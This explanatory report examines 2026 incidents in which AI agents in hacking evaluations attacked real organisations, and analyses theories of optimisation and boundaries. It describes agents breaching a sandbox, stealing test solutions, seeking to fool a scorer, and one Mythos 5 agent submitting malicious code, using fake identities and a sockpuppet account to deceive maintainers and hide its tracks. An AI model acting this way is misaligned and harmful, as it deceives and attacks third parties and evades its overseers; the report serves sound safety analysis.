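# Why Goal-Directed AI Systems Cross Boundaries, and Whether They Can Tell a Sanctioned Test from a Real Attack

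## The 2026 incidents and the two questions they raise

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. AI companies and governments test how well agents can break into computer systems, to learn what a model could do for an attacker before the public can use it. In the summer of 2026, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations that the testers had not picked as targets.

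Commentators drew two claims from the disclosures. One is that an agent optimising for an objective takes the best route to it, whatever limits people impose. The other is that an agent cannot tell a sanctioned test from a real attack. The claims often appear together, but they are closer to rival explanations, since an agent could cross a boundary either because it is indifferent to limits or because it does not know whether it is in a test. How well either explanation fits depends on how the tests worked.

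### How a hacking test works

The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag task. The agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The task prescribes no particular method, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Scoring is easy to automate because a program only has to check whether the agent submitted the right flag. But that check doesn't show whether the agent broke into the target or got the flag some other way.

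Testers run these exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The isolation is rarely total, and OpenAI's sandbox allowed access to an internal service that supplied the software packages the agent needed.

The models behind the agents learn partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one reason to distinguish the task operators set from the agent's objective, meaning what its choices actually tend to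 bring about.

A model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. Investigators rely heavily on this text, which is the closest thing they have to a record of why an agent did something. Anthropic acknowledges that the record is imperfect, because models do not always write down everything that drives an action. Even when a model writes that its surroundings must be simulated, the text alone does not show whether that thought influenced its next action.

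All three testers had also switched safeguards off. A released model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous requests or actions. A tester who left these safeguards on would learn how well they work, but little about what the model could do for someone who had got round them. So OpenAI ran its test without the classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities", and AISI wanted conditions that match what a capable human attacker could do. The practice was ordinary. "We've been doing this for years," Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But with safeguards off, containment alone has to prevent harm, and Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only if the containment is adequate.

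### The disclosures, July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. During ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, the models had escaped their sandbox and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Redwood Research, which investigated the case from outside OpenAI, later counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

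On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, spread over six test runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. OpenAI's news had prompted it to search the records of 141,006 test runs. On 9 September (the date given by Infosecurity Magazine), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own situation.

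**UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 4 August.** AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

There were other cases. On 20 July, the day before its main disclosure, OpenAI described a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In August, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

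### Three ways onto the internet

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped the incidents together although different failures caused them. He is right, and what each incident can be evidence for depends on which failure caused it.

| Tester | Internet connection | Safeguards off | Models that acted out of bounds | How the activity came to light |
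|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None intended; agents breached the sandbox | Production classifiers; refusals reduced | An unreleased research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's security team; an OpenAI alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake; the prompt denied it | Classifiers and monitoring | Early Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Opus 4.7; Claude Mythos 5; an internal research model | Reviews of old transcripts in July and August |
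| AISI | Open on purpose | The developers' cyber classifiers | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | General security monitoring on 28 July |

In this report, a "boundary" is any limit on how an agent may do a task, whether a technical barrier, a stated rule or an unstated norm. OpenAI's agents met a technical barrier and used a great deal of computation to get past it. That effort is hard to explain as a mistake about whether the outside world was real, and at least one agent wrote in its chain of thought that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

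Anthropic's agents had no barrier to break. Their prompts falsely stated that they had no internet access and did not define which systems were in scope, meaning which ones they were permitted to act on. The statement "you have no internet access" describes the environment but does not forbid using the internet. An agent that came upon a live server had therefore not broken a stated rule, and its instructions implied that no such server could be there. An honest mistake is more plausible in this set-up than in the other two, and Anthropic at first explained its incidents that way.

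AISI gave its agents an internet connection to download tools, but had not specifically told them to stay off the open internet or to leave people alone. The open-source maintainer's main protection from the agents was an unstated norm. AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed such an instruction.

The counts are not comparable across the cases either. AISI's 10 runs in 122, all with internet access, come to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 give no rate for agents that were actually online, because the total includes every run in which the company thought a model could have obtained access. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries with one another, so its 700 attackers cannot be counted as 700 independent decisions.

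Martin did see one thing in common: "they weren't being monitored". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, goes further about the OpenAI case, arguing that the company neglected basic engineering and that talk of a model's autonomy or intent lets the company escape blame. Her argument is hard to fault as an explanation of how the agents came to reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why, once they could reach them, some agents attacked and others did not. The two popular claims try to explain that difference.

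### The claims in their popular form

Peña, a tester quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), makes the first claim most bluntly, calling an agent "relentless" and saying that "it's going to want to win at all costs". NYU's *What Went Wrong*, an engineering school's summary of the views of its professor Justin Cappos, says models will pursue an assigned goal "by any means available unless explicitly trained otherwise". Trent's *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience* (2026) says the agent finds the "shortest or most effective path", which often crosses boundaries that people had assumed would hold.

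Two of these statements are weaker than they sound. Cappos makes an exception for training, so his claim is about what developers have so far trained their models to do rather than about optimisers in general. Peña was explaining that his team had to learn to add guardrails, context and rules of engagement, which would make little sense if rules had no effect on the agent.

The day after Anthropic's disclosure, the security company Sophos made the second claim, that a model that strays out of the test range cannot tell that it has left. Anthropic had already given the argument for this. Test ranges commonly include realistic details, because a crude imitation would not measure what a model can do against real defences. A target that looks real therefore "would not itself be clear evidence" that it lies outside the simulation.

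If the first claim is true in its strongest form, the second is irrelevant. An agent that wins at all costs would attack a real company whether or not it believed the company was part of a test, so better information would change nothing. If confusion was the true cause, the agent would have held back had it known the company was real, which means it was not indifferent to limits. Weaker versions of the two claims can both be true, of different models or of one model at different points in a run, so each claim has to be examined separately.

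### What has to be settled

One question is whether an optimiser crosses a boundary whenever crossing scores better. "Optimiser" covers at least two traits here, efficiency and persistence. Fortune (2026) described efficiency when it wrote that OpenAI's models chose the "easiest way to score well", while Peña's "relentless" describes persistence. An efficient agent drops a route that takes too much effort, while a persistent one keeps going. OpenAI's own description of its models going to "extreme lengths" fits persistence much better. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the investigators found no unsanctioned action, despite the open connection. That counts against the claim that optimisers cross whenever it scores better, but not decisively, since crossing may not have helped the agent in many of those runs.

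Whether stated limits make a difference is a separate question, and the one experts disagreed about most. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of OpenAI's agent that "it was asked to do something, and it did it". Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, stressed that nobody had told the models not to. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed, saying that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, assumed that the prompt did not forbid the attack and still counted the episode as a misaligned AI going rogue. Part of the dispute is about definitions, but whether a sentence forbidding the attack would have stopped it is a factual question. How agents treat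 technical barriers doesn't answer it, because those barriers limit what an agent can do, whereas a prohibition works only if it affects what the agent chooses to do.

The second question is whether a model can tell a test from reality. Sophos treats this as a fixed inability, but it could vary with the model, the evidence available to it, and how fairly it reads that evidence. The testers were unsure what their agents had understood. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and called its findings so far "a mixed picture".

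Finally, an agent that recognises a system as real may still not know whether it is allowed to attack it. The popular claim overlooks this by assuming that such an agent would know to leave the system alone. Companies regularly hire security testers to attack their live systems, which is acceptable because the testers have authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it, such as the system's owner. An agent therefore has two separate questions to answer, whether the target is real and whether it may act on it. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on each time.

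## The argument that an optimiser takes whatever route scores best

The claim that an optimising agent crosses any limit in its way is a loose version of an argument that AI theorists made long before there were agents to test it on. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks whichever available action best serves its objective.
2. The boundary is missing from that objective, or weighs little in it.
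3. A route across the boundary exists, and the agent can find it.
4. By the agent's objective, that route scores higher than staying inside the boundary or stopping.

If all four premises are true, the agent crosses the boundary. The logic is sound, so any dispute must be about the premises. Only the first concerns optimisers as such, while the rest depend on the objective, the environment and the task. A stronger sandbox can remove the route, and an objective that gives the boundary enough weight makes some other action score higher than crossing. Peña's "win at all costs" assumes that neither ever happens.

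### Chess robots, heroin and the digits of pi

The best-known early source of this argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Popular versions often leave out the final qualification.

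Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it resists being switched off. More computing power would help it play, so it breaks into other machines and steals resources. Its goal doesn't include the interests of those machines' owners, so harming them does not lower its score.

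Omohundro also considered designers who use operating-system protections to stop a system from rewriting its own code. If rewriting the code would serve its goals, he said, the system will "treat any barriers as problems to solve". He then imagined designers who give the system a revulsion to changing itself, and predicted that it would get round this too, perhaps by building a proxy to run the modified computations. This second prediction needs more support than he gave it, because whether an agent has a reason to get round a limit depends on how much of that limit its objective includes. If the objective penalises only the act of editing the code and still rewards the results, the system has a reason to build a proxy. It has no such reason if the objective penalises the results however they come about.

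The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the proxy problem "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of the Arbital page about it. When designers penalise the action that scores best, the next-best action may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In the page's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, it turns to a new drug that is not on the list. Later it considers paying people to administer the heroin.

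This pattern occurs only when the system chooses actions by their consequences and the domain is too rich for anyone to list every close variant of a forbidden action. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because there are only nine squares and no other square is equivalent to the centre. A computer network allows far too many actions to list, so an objective that heavily penalises one kind of intrusion can still leave a similar kind unpenalised.

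The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help with so many final goals. Bostrom's list includes preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their cognition, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

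Bostrom was more cautious than many people who cite him. He pointed out that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and that his thesis does not predict an agent's specific actions. He also described how an agent's conduct can change with its options while its goal stays the same. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

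### A worked example

An agent's choice of approach depends heavily on the options it has, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. Each approach has a chance of success and takes some effort, also measured in points. The value of an approach is its chance of success times 100, minus the effort.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Value |
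|---|---|---|---|
| Intended route, hard task | 0.02 | 5 | −3 |
| Intended route, easier task | 0.9 | 5 | 85 |
| Crossing the boundary | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the hard task the agent crosses the boundary, because 30 is higher than both 0 and −3. On the easier task it stays inside, because 85 is higher than 30. The objective, the boundary and the crossing route are the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the easier task might conclude that the agent respects the boundary, even though the agent gives it no weight.

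The intended route is better than giving up when its chance of success exceeds 0.05, but better than crossing only when that chance exceeds 0.35. Between those two figures, the agent crosses even though the intended route is worth trying.

Limits still affect this agent, even though it is a perfect maximiser. If better security cuts the chance of a successful crossing from 0.5 to below 0.2, the agent on the hard task stops crossing. It also stops if its objective includes a penalty of more than 30 for crossing, though a stated prohibition may not work like a penalty. But the agent gives boundaries no special weight. If the reward rises to 1,000, crossing is worth 480 and the hard intended route is worth 15, so a penalty of 30 no longer changes the agent's choice.

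In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) applied similar reasoning to conflict between AI and humanity. He argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much the AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to win a conflict, so it has less motive to start one.

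The arithmetic also explains how agents with one fixed objective could act out of bounds in some of AISI's runs and not in others, if their prospects differed from run to run. But because the argument fits both results, it can't be used to predict either until someone has estimated the chances, downsides and weights independently. Without those estimates, it is easy to see that an agent crossed a boundary and conclude that crossing must have scored best.

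### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential attempt to replace informal arguments about drives with proofs. It uses a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 making later rewards count for less.

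They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward that the best policy collects from *s* under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

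The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to shuffle a given reward function's rewards among the states. For example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up might have three possible places to end up, shutdown or either of two positions in a room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six, and a position in the room gets it in the other four, so entering the room is optimal for most of the shufflings.

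The general proof pairs reward functions with each other. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow another, identical except for the labels on the states. For every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the larger set. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set as the smaller, and the number can be strictly greater if the larger set contains further useful options. Turner and colleagues prove this way that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. They also prove that agents maximising their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive tends to be optimal even under reward functions quite unlike the game's real score.

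The theorems fall far short of showing that a trained model would break out of a sandbox. The decision process has states and actions but nothing that represents permission, so the theorems apply equally to forbidden and allowed actions. They are also about keeping options open, whereas an agent that steals the answers to a test is trying to finish a task. The theft might even reduce the agent's options, if it leads to the agent being shut down.

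Another difficulty is that the counting treats every shuffling of the rewards equally, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that specifying one may be hard. They also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent, though they still expected their main conclusions to generalise. Later theorems cover some agents that fall short of optimal, including ones that accept any good-enough option, but these are also results about tendencies across many possible targets. The part of their paper nearest to the 2026 incidents, about agents accumulating resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture without a proof.

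An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, comes closer to the idea of trespass. It divides the universe into regions, among which a superintelligent agent distributes resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the result: the agent will not mind draining a region to which it is indifferent, and will prefer to do so if the resources yield more elsewhere. This resembles an agent raiding a company's servers to solve an exercise. But the model assumes the indifference. The proof shows what follows if an agent gives the boundary no weight, but does not establish whether any given agent does so.

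### What the philosophers dispute

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks Bostrom is wrong to infer that many agents are likely to pursue something because it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

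Some people have replied to Gallow that the costs of acquiring resources would be much lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes knowledge of what the agent wants, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such knowledge.

He then asks what follows if the agent's desires really are random. In a one-off decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. So if we know nothing about the goals of an agent choosing between breaking into a company and leaving it alone, the odds are even. With three or more actions, a slight bias can appear. On a further assumption about how the desires are distributed, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In decisions with several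 stages, he also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

Testers do know something about their agents' goals, however. They have given the agent a task, and its developers have trained it to complete tasks. Gallow allows that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside because he is examining Bostrom's more general argument. For the 2026 incidents, it is the main point. If an agent is trying to retrieve a flag and the easiest way is to break into a company, it has a reason to break in, whatever agents with other goals would do. Gallow's objection therefore seriously weakens predictions about unknown superintelligences, but it weakens the four-premise argument about a particular agent and a particular test much less.

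David Thorstad's criticism more directly addresses how much weight an agent gives a boundary. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others for one.

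Thorstad has a separate objection to the theorems by Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. Dreamland now offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same counting most agents should go there. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour. The dilemma supports Thorstad's objection, since an agent's motives don't change when a modeller splits one state into a thousand.

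Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models are much less prone than simple systems to exploit a badly specified goal. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do many steps into a task. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, kept attacking a company that it had recognised as real. Thorstad's argument also doesn't depend on agents being scrupulous. He is disputing the claim that they will seek catastrophic amounts of power, and he admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples. An agent that sometimes does the same is enough to cause an incident like those of 2026.

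In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more abstract objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this doesn't specify what the action is being compared with. In the worked example, crossing gives a 0.5 chance of success, which is much better than the intended route when the task is hard and much worse when it is easy. The claim that crossing "helps with the goal" is therefore incomplete unless the alternative is specified. The four-premise argument meets this requirement by comparing crossing with staying inside and with stopping.

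*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. It models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, with randomly generated preferences over the final outcomes. Tarsney concludes that there is "an element of truth" in calling power a convergent goal. He also proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank every set of options, so in many situations the thesis does not help predict what an agent will do. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent in a hacking test has no such chance, so the thesis explains the incidents poorly even if Tarsney is right.

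### Whether language models are optimisers at all

The argument so far assumes that the agent picks the best-scoring action. Omohundro also defended this assumption. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. He argued that competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so economic and evolutionary pressure removes them, and that a self-improving AI would remove them from itself in advance. The end point is an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

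The pressure may be weaker than he supposed. Bostrom observes that an agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and it may save effort by leaving them alone. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his model but says he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce it.

Language models did not come about in the way Omohundro described. A trained model is a policy, which takes the text so far and produces the next piece of text or the next action. It need not contain a component that lists options, scores them and picks the highest. Thorstad distinguishes external optimisation, which is what training rewards, from internal optimisation, which is whatever the model has learned to pursue, if anything. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the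 optimization target* that training uses reward to adjust a model, and that the finished model does not necessarily seek reward.

Experiments with simple systems show that a trained agent does not always take the route that scores best. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It was following a tendency that had gone along with a high score in training but no longer did.

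The same doubt came up in the discussion below Arbital's page. One commenter expected any system built to maximise an explicitly defined goal to be unworkable for many reasons, and thought sophisticated AI systems might not pursue explicit goals at all. Someone replied that other designs would probably turn out to involve maximising something over a large space of options once their details were filled in, though neither side could point to a working system.

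An agent can reasonably be called a maximiser because of how it behaves, whatever its internal machinery, but only if the objective inferred from its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others. Otherwise the premise is empty, because almost any behaviour maximises something if the observer can choose the objective afterwards. The key-collecting agent, for example, is an excellent maximiser of keys.

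Tom Everitt and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They estimated from small subtasks what a model could do, then checked how fully it used those capabilities on a larger task. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. Those models are older than the agents of 2026, which may well be more goal-directed. Still, the result suggests treating the first premise as a matter of degree. An agent can be goal-directed enough to cross a boundary and still fall well short of always taking the best route.

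### Efficient, or just persistent?

Omohundro listed efficient use of resources among the drives he expected advanced AI systems to have. The long, resource-intensive route that OpenAI's models took out of their sandbox looks inefficient.

One way to reconcile them is to separate the company's costs from the agent's score. Computation costs the company money, but it lowers the agent's score only if the objective counts that cost. With no deductions from the score in the worked example, crossing is worth 50 on the hard task, the intended route 2 and stopping still 0. An agent scored this way never prefers to stop while any approach has some chance of working. Bostrom describes an agent like this, which has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps counting them, because each check adds a little certainty and nothing else it could do is worth more.

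An agent that does count its effort can also end up on a long route. Suppose it expects the crossing to take 20 units of effort, for a 0.5 chance of a reward worth 100 units. It uses the 20 and finds that it needs another 20 for the same chance. It can't recover the effort it has already used, so the expected value of continuing is 30 again. After five rounds it has used 100 units, as much as the reward is worth, although continuing looked better than stopping at every point. A long route therefore doesn't show that the agent judged the whole journey worthwhile at the start.

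Training may instead have left the agent with a habit of trying the next thing without weighing up whether to. A tester could distinguish these explanations by penalising each extra step under the agent's own objective. A maximiser would stop once the penalty for the next step exceeded its expected gain, while an agent with the habit would keep going.

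## What makes a boundary bind an agent

People impose at least four kinds of limit on agents, and these work so differently that an agent could ignore one kind and respect another. The claim that agents take the best route whatever the limits may therefore be too broad, since it implies that no limit affects an agent's choices.

### Barriers, instructions, implied scope and norms

A technical barrier, such as a blocked network connection, stops an agent whether or not it is inclined to respect the barrier, until it finds a way through. An explicit instruction works only if the agent takes it into account, so it can fail without any technical fault.

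A task can also imply a scope that nobody has written down. If a tester asks an agent to retrieve a flag from a machine on a fictional company's network, most people would understand that a stranger's server is off limits. The agent has to infer this and can get it wrong. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, whose prompt stated no scope, assumed that a real company was a legitimate target, partly because its name matched the fictional company's.

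General norms, such as not deceiving strangers, apply to every task but rarely appear in a task's instructions, so a model has to learn them in training. They can therefore help in situations that no tester foresaw, but a tester can't confirm from the prompt that the model has learned them.

A limit can be of several kinds at once. A locked door keeps people out and is also evidence that the owner wants them kept out. An agent that runs into a blocked connection could similarly conclude that the connection is outside its scope, or it could treat the block as a fault to work around.

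### Obstacles, penalties and side constraints

A boundary of any kind can affect an agent's decision in different ways. It may only be an obstacle, which makes a route harder or less likely to succeed but gives the agent no other reason to avoid it. Omohundro expected advanced systems to treat barriers this way. Crossing the boundary may instead carry a penalty, which the agent subtracts from the value of the route.

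A boundary can also be a side constraint, which removes an option before the agent compares the rest. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick pointed out that someone whose goal is to minimise violations of rights might have to punish an innocent person to stop an angry mob from doing worse. Someone who treats rights as side constraints would refuse, even though the mob would then violate more rights. Nozick left open whether such constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe.

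A penalty and a side constraint can produce the same behavior until the reward changes. In the hard task from the earlier worked example, the designers could add either a penalty of 50 for crossing the boundary or a side constraint against crossing it.

| | Reward of 100 | Reward of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the intended route | −3 | 15 |
| Value of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Value of crossing, no penalty | 30 | 480 |
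| Value of crossing, penalty of 50 | −20 | 430 |
| Choice under the penalty | Stop | Cross |
| Choice under the side constraint | Stop | Intended route |

At a reward of 100 both agents stop, so an observer could not tell them apart. At 1,000 the agent with the penalty crosses, while the agent with the side constraint tries the intended route, which is now worth the effort. Deterring the agent with the penalty would require a penalty above 465 at a reward of 1,000 and above 4,785 at a reward of 10,000. A penalty fixed in advance therefore keeps working only if the agent never meets a task with a much larger reward than its designers planned for.

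The constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 textbook by the mathematician Eitan Altman, expresses limits of this sort mathematically. It adds a cost to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary decision process and poses this problem:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

E is the average over everything that might happen, and *d* is a limit. Suppose each attempt to cross counts as 1 towards that limit. If *d* is 0, the agent may not follow any policy with a chance of crossing, which amounts to a side constraint. If *d* is 0.1 and the reward is 1,000, the best policy is to cross 10 per cent of the time and take the intended route otherwise, which gives an average value of 61.5. A larger reward would not raise that 10 per cent. But among 1,000 agents following this policy, about 100 would cross, so a constraint on the average is much weaker than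 Nozick's.

Penalties are also weaker if they apply only when someone notices the crossing. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty of 50 reduces the agent's expected total by only 25, so crossing gains it 5 on average even when the reward is 100. An agent that crosses also gains from making detection less likely.

A side constraint is weakest where the agent has to decide whether it applies. A constraint against attacking real companies does not restrict an agent that has concluded the company is fictional. If the agent is unsure, a constraint that forbids any risk of attacking a real company may rule out most of a hacking exercise. A constraint that tolerates a 5 per cent risk is no longer an absolute prohibition, because it lets the agent take risks up to that limit.

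OpenAI's agents appear, from their behaviour, to have treated one explicit rule as an obstacle. In the ExploitGym tasks, they were instructed to exploit the target only through one specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, found that agents on the message board worked out their flags by another method within hours. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

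The agents worried about a check that OpenAI had never set up. An agent that ignored the rule could have submitted its flag and received full marks. The rule strongly affected what the agents did, but they took it as information about scoring rather than as a limit on how they could work.

### The British tests

The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests had far fewer rules to disobey. AISI used its 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) with a new one. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, completing the breakdown by model.

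| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a public software project on GitHub. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the task. It submitted malicious code to the project, apparently hoping to gain a way into its target. It then researched the project's two maintainers, emailed both under invented names, and used a second GitHub account to endorse its own submission.

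SC Media identifies Sinan Can Demir as the person who warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and used the second account to discredit him. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look independent. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It knew that it was creating a false impression, whatever it believed about whether the people involved were real.

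The other actions included planting instructions for automated coding tools to follow. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A member of the public ran some of the malicious code, but did so in an isolated environment as a precaution. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

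No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its systems, but the agents had little need to, because they already had internet access. Mythos 5 did break a general norm against deceiving and attacking strangers, and arguably went beyond the implied scope of the exercise. AISI (2026) later described alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". If "given" means only explicitly stated, hardly any limit was at stake in these runs.

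Several outside observers thought the result was predictable. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. AISI partly agrees. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* says the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions.

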